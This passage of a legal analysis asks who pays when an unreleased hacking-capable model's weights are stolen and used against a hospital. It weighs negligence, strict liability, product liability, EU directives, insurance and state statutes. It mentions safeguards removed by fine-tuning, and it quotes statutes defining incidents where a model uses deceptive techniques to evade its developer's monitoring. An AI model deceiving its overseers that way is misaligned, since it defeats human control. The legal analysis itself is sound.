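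Cases on stolen personal data look more promising. In *Dittman v. UPMC*, employees sued a medical centre after a breach exposed their social security numbers, tax forms and bank details. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that an employer must take reasonable care of sensitive data that it stores on an internet-accessible system. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2019) described this as the first state supreme court decision to formally recognise such a duty. But UPMC had collected the data from the people the breach harmed, whereas the hospital in State D entrusted nothing to the developer. If a judge extended *Dittman* to the hospital, it would be hard to explain why the developer did not owe the same duty to everyone with a computer.

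### How careful is careful enough?

If a duty exists, a jury would compare the developer with a reasonably careful company in the same position. Specialists must use the skill they have, and *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing fault through AI systems, would hold developers to the standard of a prudent expert. Courts usually treat a failure to meet industry safety standards as a strong sign of negligence, but a company can follow the usual practice and still be negligent. *Operational Agency* cites the classic example of tugboat owners, whom a court expected to carry radio receivers for weather warnings whether or not other owners did. English law is more lenient with professionals. Under its *Bolam* test, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes, a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of colleagues accepts the practice as proper.

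A developer that broke a statutory security duty would be in a worse position, because under the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010) an unexcused breach of a safety statute can itself be negligence. (The Restatements are summaries of American case law by the American Law Institute, which judges often follow but do not have to.)

There is little settled practice on guarding weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. If a foreign intelligence service had taken the weights, the developer could plausibly argue that no reasonable precaution would have stopped it. That argument would be much weaker if a contractor with a laptop had taken them.

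Judges and scholars sometimes assess a precaution with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Under this formula, omitting a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. If the precaution only reduces the risk, P is the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that this definition of negligence is debated. Jury instructions rarely include the formula, but it shows which facts the two sides would dispute.

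In a hypothetical example, extra security would cost the developer $30 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft from 3% to 1%. If a theft would cause $2 billion of harm to other people, the expected saving is 2% of $2 billion, or $40 million a year. That exceeds the cost of the security, so omitting it is careless. If a theft would cause only $1 billion of harm, the expected saving is $20 million a year, and the developer can reasonably do without the extra security. The expected saving equals the cost when a theft would cause $1.5 billion of harm.

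The answer depends just as much on how well the security works. If it cut the chance of theft only to 2%, the expected saving at $2 billion of harm would fall to $20 million, and leaving out the security would no longer be careless. Nobody has reliable figures for the chance of theft or the harm. RAND's estimates leave out how often thefts happen, and any estimate of the harm from a stolen model is a guess about crimes that mostly haven't happened. Each side could probably find an expert whose numbers supported its case.

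The hospital's own loss is too small to show that the developer should have taken the precaution, since 2% of $40 million is only $800,000. The hospital has to either show how much harm a stolen model could do to everyone or point to a cheaper precaution. Suppose an alarm on large file transfers would have cost $1 million a year and cut the chance of theft by half a percentage point. Even if a theft would do only $1 billion of harm, the expected saving would be $5 million, and the developer would have trouble explaining why it had no alarm.

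The hospital could also argue that the formula should count what security saves the developer itself. If a theft would cost the developer $600 million, the $30 million programme would save it $12 million a year on average. The net cost would be $18 million, which is less than the $20 million saving to others even when a theft does only $1 billion of harm. Scholars disagree about whether a defendant's own savings belong in the formula.

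Some critics don't want juries to make these judgements. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that judges and juries without special expertise would write the first real standards for leading models, and would base them on the peculiar facts of whichever cases came up. Courts can hear expert witnesses, but van der Merwe and colleagues warn that many of the best ones have close professional and social ties to the companies. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best foundation courts have, largely because it is flexible enough for general-purpose technology, but he thinks the fear of lawsuits will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. In the example case, an internal memo warning that contractors could copy the weights would help the hospital prove a breach of duty, so a cynical developer might prefer not to commission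 one.

### Would better security have saved the hospital?

The hospital also has to show that the attack would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. On the invented figures, better security would have cut the chance of theft from 3% to 1%. That would prevent two thefts in three, so it would more likely than not have prevented this one, and the hospital can barely meet the test. If better security cut the chance only to 2%, it would prevent just one theft in three, and the hospital would need specific evidence that the security would have caught this contractor. Judges are wary of bare statistics, so the hospital would want such evidence even in the first case.

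The developer could argue that the gang would have attacked with a published model, such as Kimi K3, if it had never found the stolen one. That argument is weaker if the stolen model was much better at intrusion. The hospital also might not know which model the gang used. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a woman who loses her bank login to a thief and never learns that AI was involved.

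### Crimes between the carelessness and the harm

Causation is harder to prove because two sets of criminals acted after the developer did. The main rule on such crimes is section 449 of the second Restatement of Torts, set out in the Michigan case *Johnston v. Harris*. Under that rule, a third person's crime does not protect a defendant from liability if the likelihood of that crime is "the hazard or one of the hazards which makes the actor negligent". The Supreme Court of California has quoted an earlier version. For example, leaving a storeroom of explosives unlocked is careless because a thief might get in, and if the theft excused the owner, the duty to lock the door would mean nothing.

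This rule favours the hospital. Weak security around a powerful hacking model is careless largely because someone might take the model and use it for crime, and that is what happened. In *Dittman*, the Pennsylvania court similarly rejected UPMC's argument that the hackers' crimes removed its duty, because the breach was "within the scope of the risk created by" UPMC (quoted in Fenwick's *Pennsylvania High Court's Dittman Ruling Makes It Harder To Dismiss Data Breach*). Some courts have even reasoned this way about cars. In *Torrack v. Corpamerica, Inc* (1958), a Delaware Superior Court judge thought that the better-reasoned decisions held careless owners liable for harm caused by a foreseeable car thief.

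The case that best supports the developer is that of Kathryn Steinle, whose death was the earlier killing that James mentioned in *Lopez*. In 2015 a federal ranger left a loaded pistol in a backpack in his parked car in San Francisco, and someone smashed the car's windows and took the backpack. Four days later, about half a mile away, a man found the pistol wrapped in a cloth near a bench on a pier. He fired it, apparently aimlessly, and the bullet bounced off the ground and killed Steinle. Judge Graber (2021) wrote the opinion in *James Steinle v. United States* for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. She listed six events between the parked car and the death, and held that the connection was too remote for any reasonable jury to find that the ranger's carelessness was the legal cause. She did not decide whether the ranger had owed Steinle a duty.

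*Steinle* makes *Lopez* less useful to the hospital, because James had decided only that the Ramos family's allegations deserved a hearing. Courthouse News reported that the trial judge in *Steinle* would have rejected the claim even if the thief had carried the gun directly to the bench, which is further than Graber needed to go. The Ninth Circuit (2026) relied on *Steinle* again in February 2026 to reject another claim over a death, also for lack of legal causation.

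The example case has about as many steps. The contractor copies the weights and posts them; the gang downloads them, removes the safeguards and starts the agent; the agent picks the hospital. A judge who only counted the steps would probably rule for the developer. But Graber was also troubled by how much had happened by chance. She compared the case with one in which a boy gave a friend a packet of cigarettes, and another boy bumped into the friend, who dropped a lit cigarette and set fire to a stack of telephone poles. The example case involves no accident of that sort, because the gang wanted a model that could break into computers and used it for that purpose. The hospital has the better argument on this point, though a judge who dislikes the consequences of liability could easily call the chain of events too long.

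The developer may argue that the gang broke the chain of causation by removing the model's safeguards. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* discusses a related defence, that a user tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards. It suggests that the developer would have to prove who the user was, that the user tricked the model, and possibly that the safeguards were good enough. That last point would be hard to prove for stolen weights, because fine-tuning can remove the safeguards.

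The agent's choice of victim is the newest link in the causal chain, since no human chose the hospital. The developer could argue that this choice was unforeseeable, but the argument is probably weak. In *Ileto v. Glock*, a 2003 decision that James followed, the Ninth Circuit explained that a judge deciding on duty considers whether a general kind of carelessness is likely to lead to a general kind of harm. The defendant need not have foreseen the particular victim. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. They think the developer could at least arguably have foreseen this.

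### The gun makers' victory over Mexico

A developer would probably also cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico had sued seven American gun makers, alleging that they sold guns in ways they knew would arm drug cartels. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, a 2005 federal statute, bars most suits against gun makers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. The Act makes an exception for makers that knowingly break laws on selling guns, and Mexico argued that the exception applied because the makers had aided illegal sales by dealers. All nine justices rejected the argument. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes Justice Elena Kagan as writing that a manufacturer does not become an accomplice of every independent retailer it fails to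 control.

The ruling would make it hard to call the developer the gang's accomplice, since aiding a crime requires some intention to help it succeed. But the hospital can argue negligence instead, which requires only carelessness. The justices also did not decide whether the makers legally caused Mexico's losses, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* points out. The Congressional Research Service reports that the appeals court had held that they did.

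More importantly, no federal statute protects AI developers as the 2005 Act protects gun makers. In *Ileto*, the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2003 that shooting victims could sue Glock for allegedly fostering an illegal market in its guns. After Congress passed the Act, the same court held in 2009 that it barred the claim against Glock. The gun cases could still help developers, because van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have shielded gun makers from liability for foreseeable misuse partly on policy grounds. They expect states to differ over AI as they have over guns.

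### Losses that are only financial

Negligence law mainly compensates people for bodily injury and damaged property, and for the financial losses that result. The economic loss rule bars most claims for financial loss alone. A builder who carelessly cuts a power cable has to pay the cable's owner, but usually doesn't have to pay the shops that lost a day's trade. Without such a rule, one mistake could lead to an almost unlimited number of claims. In 2019 California's highest court applied the rule to bar claims by businesses near Los Angeles that lost customers when a huge gas leak drove residents out of the area.

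The hospital's claim therefore depends on how it lost the $40 million. If the attack ruined scanners or other machines, the hospital can claim for damaged property. Patients injured in the attack would have their own claims. If the hospital mostly lost fees and paid consultants to restore its systems, the developer would argue that the loss was purely financial. The hospital's best reply is that scrambled files and unusable computers are damaged property. American courts have disagreed with one another about that, often in insurance disputes.

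The Pennsylvania court in *Dittman* was more generous, holding that a claimant can recover purely financial losses if the duty arose independently of any contract between the parties, according to JD Supra. California courts don't have to follow that decision. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers fits that description well, but California has not adopted his proposal.

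### What 15% of the fault costs

Suppose the hospital wins, and the jury assigns 15% of the fault to the developer and the rest to the contractor and the gang. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The developer owes $6 million (15% of $40 million), and the hospital has to collect the other $34 million from people who can't pay or can't be found. Under joint and several liability, the hospital can collect all $40 million from the developer. The developer can then try to recover $34 million from the contractor and the gang, with little hope of success.

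States combine the two rules in different ways. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common compromise that makes a defendant liable for all the damages only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold, often 50% or 51%. Under such a rule, the developer, with 15% of the fault, would owe $6 million. California instead divides the damages by type. Since 1986, its defendants have been jointly liable for economic damages, such as repair bills and lost income, but only severally liable for non-economic damages, such as pain and suffering. The hospital's losses would be economic damages, so in California the same developer could owe all $40 million.

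The term "economic damages" is easily confused with the economic loss rule, which determines whether the hospital can sue for its losses at all. That rule probably bars the suit unless some of the hospital's property was damaged. If some was, the hospital can claim for the damage and for the income it lost as a result, and the developer is jointly liable for the total.

The hospital's own carelessness would reduce the award. If it had kept no backups and the jury assigned it 10% of the fault, most states would cut its award from $40 million to $36 million. Many states award nothing to a victim whose fault reaches 50% or 51%, and a few award nothing to a victim with any fault.

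### How mock jurors divide the blame

Nguyen and colleagues published an experiment in November 2026 on how people assign these percentages when an AI system is involved. They recruited 199 Americans through the online research platform Prolific and gave each two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. After some training in legal fault, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again among the other three. In a third round, participants learned rules about who pays and could see how much money each percentage came to.

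Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system at least once, for a total of 97 such answers. When participants had to reassign that fault, they gave some of it to the victim, the user or both, rather than all of it to the company, in 71 of the 97 answers (73%). This figure overstates the effect, because a participant who scales up the three remaining shares in proportion will also raise the victim's and the user's. After allowing for scaling, Nguyen and colleagues found extra blame for the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

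Three participants who judged the leaked manuscript illustrate the difference. Each began with 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI system. One moved the AI system's 15 points to the company. Another raised the other three shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user, so the company's share fell.

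The rules about money had little effect. When participants learned of a rule with a threshold, only 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the control group. One participant lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, enough to preserve the compensation, and gave essentially the same reasons as before. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislatures could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable without much risk that jurors would invent fault to help victims. Their evidence is fairly thin, because the estimated effect of the 51% threshold for joint liability was 6.8 percentage points, with a margin of error that ranged from slightly below zero to almost 15.

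The experiment does not show how a jury would treat the developer in the example case. Participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and they never heard witnesses or deliberated with other jurors. The company in each case had deployed the AI system itself, so no participant had to weigh careless storage of a model against its theft. Still, some jurors would probably want to blame the agent, since it picked the hospital. If they shifted that blame to the gang instead of the developer, the hospital would lose $400,000 for every percentage point under several liability, but nothing under joint and several liability.

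The data-loss case is the closest to the hospital's situation. The victim managed a shared server and had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels. In the second round, participants gave him 41% of the fault on average. The same share would cut the hospital's $40 million to about $23.5 million. The researchers wrote the case to make the victim look about half to blame, so the figure does not predict what a typical hospital would face. But the developer's lawyers would ask when the hospital last tested its backups.

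## Can a developer be liable even if it was careful?

If the jury decides that the developer guarded its weights as well as any reasonable company could have, even though the contractor got them out, the hospital loses its negligence claim, however bad the damage. It could still bring two claims that don't require proof of carelessness, one for abnormally dangerous activities and one for defective products. Both would probably fail in the example case, though the dangerous-activities claim has a precedent with similar facts, in which two companies had to pay for an explosion that thieves had set off.

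### The explosives store near Anchorage

Under the second Restatement of Torts (1977), abnormally dangerous activities are subject to strict liability. A judge decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by weighing six factors: how high the risk is, how great the harm is likely to be, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community. Not every factor has to favour the victim.

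The closest precedent for stolen weights is the Supreme Court of Alaska's *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978). In December 1973, four young men broke into a storage magazine north of Anchorage and set a charge that detonated about 80,000 pounds of explosives, apparently to cover up their own recent theft of explosives from the magazine. The blast damaged buildings more than two miles away. The claimants sued du Pont, which leased the magazine, and Yukon Equipment, which ran it, for the property damage.

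The companies argued that they had stored the explosives on land the government had set aside for that purpose, and that a judge had to weigh all six factors before holding them liable. The court thought the factors would probably support liability, but it refused to apply them to explosives because asking about the degree of risk and the suitability of the location would bring back a negligence standard. It also said more than a century of decisions had already settled that strict liability applies to explosives. One justice preferred the six factors but reached the same result.

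The companies also blamed the thieves. The court replied that a later crime ends liability only if, looking back, it seems "highly extraordinary" that the defendant's conduct led to the harm. The companies knew that intruders had broken into their magazines at least six times before, mostly to steal explosives. The court did not find it extraordinary that thieves would destroy a building to cover up a theft. An explosion was also exactly the harm risked by storing explosives at the site. The court thought the loss should fall on the business that created this risk for its own benefit, rather than on neighbours who merely suffered from it.

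A hospital suing the developer could use much of this reasoning. The developer also keeps something dangerous for its own profit, and the hospital has no connection with the developer other than the damage. If outsiders had tried to steal the weights before, those attempts would resemble the six break-ins.

The analogy is weaker on how the harm happens. Stored explosives can destroy the neighbourhood around them, while weights on a server hurt nobody until someone copies and runs them. Stolen weights are more like the explosives that the four men had already carried off. If the men had used those to blow open a bank in another state, the bank would have been in the hospital's position. The Alaska court did not have to decide whether a bank in that position could sue.

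Other courts have been less favourable to victims. Ramakrishnan cites a 2013 decision by North Carolina's highest court that merely possessing a legal but dangerous object does not make the owner automatically liable when someone takes it and commits a crime. He also cites a 2008 Florida decision about a death from stolen anthrax. Although anthrax is very dangerous to store, the duty the court recognised was a negligence duty to take reasonable care against theft. Not every state follows Alaska's rule on explosives, either. NMOneSource's *Explosives; ultrahazardous activities; absolute liability*, a New Mexico jury instruction, applies strict liability to people who use explosives but leaves storage to the law of negligence and nuisance.

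### Are powerful weights abnormally dangerous?

California judges use the six factors, and they would have to work through each one because there is no long line of cases on model weights. The hospital's strongest argument would be the severity of the harm, especially if the developer had withheld the model from release because of its hacking abilities.

The hospital has a harder time showing that reasonable care cannot remove the risk. Access limits and alarms can usually stop a contractor from stealing a model, which suggests that ordinary negligence law is enough. The hospital's argument would be stronger if a foreign intelligence service had stolen the model. It can still point out that this developer took every reasonable precaution and lost its model anyway, but one loss is weak evidence about the activity as a whole.

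Under the third Restatement, an activity in common usage cannot be abnormally dangerous. Storing the weights of the strongest models is not yet common, because few companies can train them, but that may change. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous abilities to spread, and quotes an April 2026 prediction by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that open Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. It seems strange that a developer could then escape strict liability because its rivals had built equally dangerous models.

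The place where a developer stores its weights hardly helps either side's case. Moving explosives away from houses makes an explosion less harmful, but stolen weights can be used to disable a hospital just as easily wherever they were stored.

The type of loss is another obstacle. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, supports strict liability but concedes that courts have traditionally reserved it for risks of injury and property damage, not financial loss or data theft. He thinks courts could extend the rule, particularly where a computer attack has physical effects. An attack on a hospital could easily have such effects. Still, a California judge would probably reject the claim, and a legislature is more likely than a court to make developers strictly liable for stolen weights.

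### The argument for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing the most advanced models to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If a tiger injures a neighbour, its owner has to pay even if the cage was a good one, a rule known as strict liability. Porcaro makes a similar argument about hacking. Developers themselves say that their models are getting better at breaking into computers and that no safeguard is perfect, so some risk remains however careful they are. Strict liability would also spare juries from deciding what reasonable care means in a field where the research changes constantly.

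A further argument, made in a 2026 manuscript by Weil, is that negligence law cannot deal with harms that nobody knows how to prevent, because a court has no omitted precaution to point to. Ramakrishnan disagrees, because courts can find the activity itself careless. He quotes a British judge, Lord Reid, who wrote in 1951 that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. On that reasoning, a developer that trained a hacking model it could not protect from foreign spies might be negligent for training it. Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes refuse to let juries condemn an entire activity, but he doubts that they would be so lenient with a dangerous AI system.

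Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers do not capture all the benefits of their models. Suppose a model earns its developer $100 million, gives other people $500 million of benefits they don't pay for, and causes $200 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Society gains $400 million overall. But if the developer has to pay for all the harm, it loses $100 million, so it won't offer the model. Under a negligence rule, it would offer the model, and the victims would bear the $200 million.

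In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes to solve this with grants, tax credits or prizes for the kinds of AI development that benefit the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a developer handles particular requests. A developer that had to pay whenever a user misused a piece of code would train its model to refuse to write such code, even for the many people with good reasons to ask. Only a subsidy for the ability to write that kind of code would correct this, and he doubts that any government could run such a scheme.

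His objection is much weaker for stolen weights. A developer that is strictly liable only for what happens after a theft has a reason to spend more on security and keep fewer copies, but no reason to make its model less useful to lawful customers. It might also refuse to give outside safety testers a copy, or decide not to train the most dangerous models, and the public could lose something in either case. But these losses look small compared with those from making developers pay for every misuse of a model they sell.

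### Losses larger than the company

Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability works badly when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. In one example, a developer worth $5 billion has a model that could cause $200 billion of damage and can choose between three safety programmes. The developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability under a strict rule is the chance of disaster multiplied by $5 billion. His figures for cost and risk imply the following totals.

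| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected liability | Total for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

A developer that cared only about money would choose the basic programme. The comprehensive one would cost $190 million more, but would reduce the expected damage to everyone by $1.8 billion.

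Under negligence, a developer owes nothing if a jury finds that it took enough care, which gives it another way to save money. If the jury would accept the advanced programme, the developer can avoid liability by spending $50 million, which is less than the basic programme's total of $60 million. But the comprehensive programme's benefits to society justify its cost, so a jury that applied the Hand formula properly would demand it. Avoiding liability would then cost the developer $200 million, so it would choose the basic programme instead. On Ramakrishnan's own figures, negligence reliably encourages only the advanced programme, and only if juries demand less care than they should, though he thinks it gives a significant incentive to adopt either of the stronger programmes.

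*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his proposals, combines strict liability with wider use of punitive damages. Lawsuits over smaller accidents would make developers pay in advance for the risk of a disaster whose damages they could not afford. After the attack on the hospital, for example, a court could award the $40 million plus a sum for the much larger disaster that the same stolen model might have caused. American law would have to change a good deal first. Punitive damages normally require malice or reckless indifference, which a careful developer has not shown, and the US Supreme Court has said that few awards above nine times the compensation will be constitutional. For the hospital, that suggests a ceiling of about $360 million in punitive damages.

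The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, proposes a narrower rule in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). Its model bill would make developers strictly liable only for catastrophes, which include at least 100 deaths, at least $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months. The hospital's $40 million is far below the financial threshold, so the hospital would have to show that disabling one hospital was a significant disruption, or that the gang had attacked many other victims in the same year.

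Under a special rule in the institute's summary, developers that release weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The summary has no equivalent rule for theft. A victim could rely on the general rule, which makes a developer liable for all catastrophic harm "caused by its model". But the developer would surely reply that the thieves caused the harm, so a legislature that wants to cover stolen weights would do better to mention them explicitly.

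### Product liability in the United States

American product law makes manufacturers pay for some injuries from defective products without proof of carelessness. Courts have not settled whether AI models count as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial judge in Florida held that a chatbot did. Judges in California have disagreed about whether social media platforms do.

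The hospital would probably lose even if a court called the model a product, because product liability rules apply to companies that sell or otherwise distribute products, and the developer did neither. Ramakrishnan considers an almost identical case, in which an insider steals a poorly protected model and uses it to kill people, and concludes that negligence applies but product liability does not. He reaches the same conclusion when a developer lends a model to a trusted tester and an insider there steals it.

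A court could decide to treat storage as a kind of distribution, but that would distort the law. Everyone in the chain of distribution can be liable for a defective product, so a hobbyist who innocently passed on a copy might become liable too. The model also has no obvious defect. It broke into the hospital's computers because it was good at hacking and the wrong people had it.

### The European directive

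European product law will soon become much more favourable to victims of faulty software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and expressly lists software as a product. It covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text, which the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) summarises, gave the date as 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024).

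Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements in deciding this. The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but several presumptions help. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to hand over relevant evidence, if the product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption.

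The directive also does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim when a third party's act contributed to the damage. In the earlier example of several liability, a developer with 15% of the fault owed $6 million of the $40 million. Under the directive, it would owe an injured person full damages and could then try to recover some of the money from others.

The hospital could not recover its $40 million under the directive, even if State D is an EU member, because only natural persons, not organisations, can claim. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes and property used exclusively for professional purposes, which would include the hospital's scanners. A patient injured by the attack could claim for the injury and the resulting loss of income, and an insurer that had paid the patient could take over the claim.

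### Was the stolen model ever on the market?

Injured patients would face a different problem, because the directive exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Placing a product on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The developer in the example case supplied nothing, and the contractor who posted the weights was not acting for the developer. The 1985 rules had a similar defence, and in *Veedfald* (2001) the EU's highest court said it was mainly for cases where someone other than the producer had taken the product out of the manufacturing process. Theft fits that description well, so the defence would probably succeed.

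The developer might weaken this defence by using the model internally, as AI companies often do with their strongest models before release. Under the directive, putting a product into service means using it commercially in the EU for the first time, and a company that makes a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. If the developer's staff in Dublin had used the unreleased model to write code, patients could argue that the developer had put it into service. The developer would reply that it never put the stolen copy into service and that the copy in Dublin did no harm. The directive has no rule on how to treat identical copies of software in this situation.

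If the developer were already selling access to the model in Europe, it could not easily claim that the model had never reached the market. But the patients would still have to show that the model was defective. The directive's reference to cybersecurity fits software that attackers can take over better than it fits a company's poor protection of its own servers. The patients might instead argue that the model was defective because the gang could easily remove its safeguards. The developer could answer that nobody is entitled to expect safeguards that no one knows how to build. It could also argue that the model became defective only when the gang altered it. One of the directive's defences covers defects that could not have been discovered at the time, but it would not help much because developers know that fine-tuning can remove safeguards.

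Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, therefore lists product liability as a check on people who deploy modified models. The rule is useful against a European business that builds a product on leaked weights, but it does almost nothing against the gang, which already owes the patients compensation and is hiding from them.

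### The directive that the EU abandoned

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have been more useful to the hospital. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, with rules on disclosing evidence and a presumption of causation. It would not have made developers strictly liable, but it would have covered organisations as well as individuals. The EU abandoned it in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). The hospital would therefore have to rely on negligence law in California, or in State D if a court there accepted the case.

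### Insurance and nuclear-style caps

A large AI company can pay $40 million in damages, but if a theft leads to attacks on thousands of organisations at once, even a victim with a perfect legal claim might collect only a small part of its loss. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) suggests requiring liability insurance for anyone who trains or deploys advanced AI. This would make more money available to pay each claim. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect a developer's security and charge more if it was poor, which might prevent some thefts.

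Insurers prefer risks that they can estimate and that don't all cause losses at the same time. The risk from stolen weights is hard to estimate because no finished leading model is publicly known to have been stolen, and one theft could produce claims around the world at once. Ramakrishnan points out that general-purpose models have so many possible misuses that their makers will struggle to insure against them. Compulsory insurance would probably come with a limit on each policy, and victims would bear any loss above it unless the developer could pay the rest.

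Nuclear power offers a model for such limits. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, plant operators must buy commercial insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, all of them contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together provide roughly $16 billion, and the operators' liability is capped at that amount. Kierans and colleagues think a similar cap could encourage AI developers to accept certification of their safety practices. They also note that nuclear operators are responsible for harm that third parties cause if security was inadequate, and argue that AI companies should likewise be responsible for misuse of their systems.

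A fund like this would pay the hospital in full, and probably much faster than a lawsuit, if the law covered cyberattacks that used stolen models. After a $200 billion disaster, however, $16 billion would cover only 8% of the losses. Pooling would also be harder to arrange than it was for nuclear power, because the United States has dozens of reactors but only a few companies train the most powerful models, and the disaster itself might bankrupt one of them.

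If the liable companies are insolvent, or nobody is liable under the EU directive, a member state may compensate victims through a national scheme, preferably without using public revenue. The directive doesn't require any state to create one, and the option covers only the injured people the directive protects, so the hospital would need a separate scheme.

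## What must developers do by statute to guard weights and report their loss?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws since 2024 on how developers of the most powerful models protect their weights. On the day the contractor stole the weights in the example case, none of the three state laws would have required the developer to report the theft. EU rules probably would have required a report within five days, but only if they apply to unreleased models. None of these laws lets the hospital sue for compensation.

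### A security plan the developer writes itself

The developer in the example case is in California, where the main duties come from *California SB 53* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers "frontier developers", which train general-purpose models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most of the security duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. We assume the developer is one of them.

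A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. Among other things, the framework must describe the company's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. This closely fits the example case, in which a contractor took an unreleased model.

But SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A developer that promises an alarm on every large file transfer and then ignores the alarm has broken the law. If another developer promises only "appropriate access controls", a prosecutor would struggle to show that it broke such a vague promise, even if its weights were less safe. A company can also redact its published framework to protect its security. New York's text is slightly stricter because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires only a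 description of how the developer "approaches" each one.

California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Better security cost $30 million a year in the earlier example, so a developer would not buy it just to avoid the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will impose nearly the same duties from 1 January 2027. Its penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it might not cover the developer if nobody there had used the model.

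Illinois has the same penalties and also requires independent audits. Its governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). From then on, large developers must have an audit every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. If an auditor had criticised how contractors got access to weights, the hospital's lawyers would have some of their best evidence before the lawsuit began.

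### When a theft becomes reportable

All three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It means any of the following:

1. "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights that "results in death or bodily injury";
2. harm that follows when a "catastrophic risk" becomes real;
3. "loss of control" of a frontier model that kills or injures someone;
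4. a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

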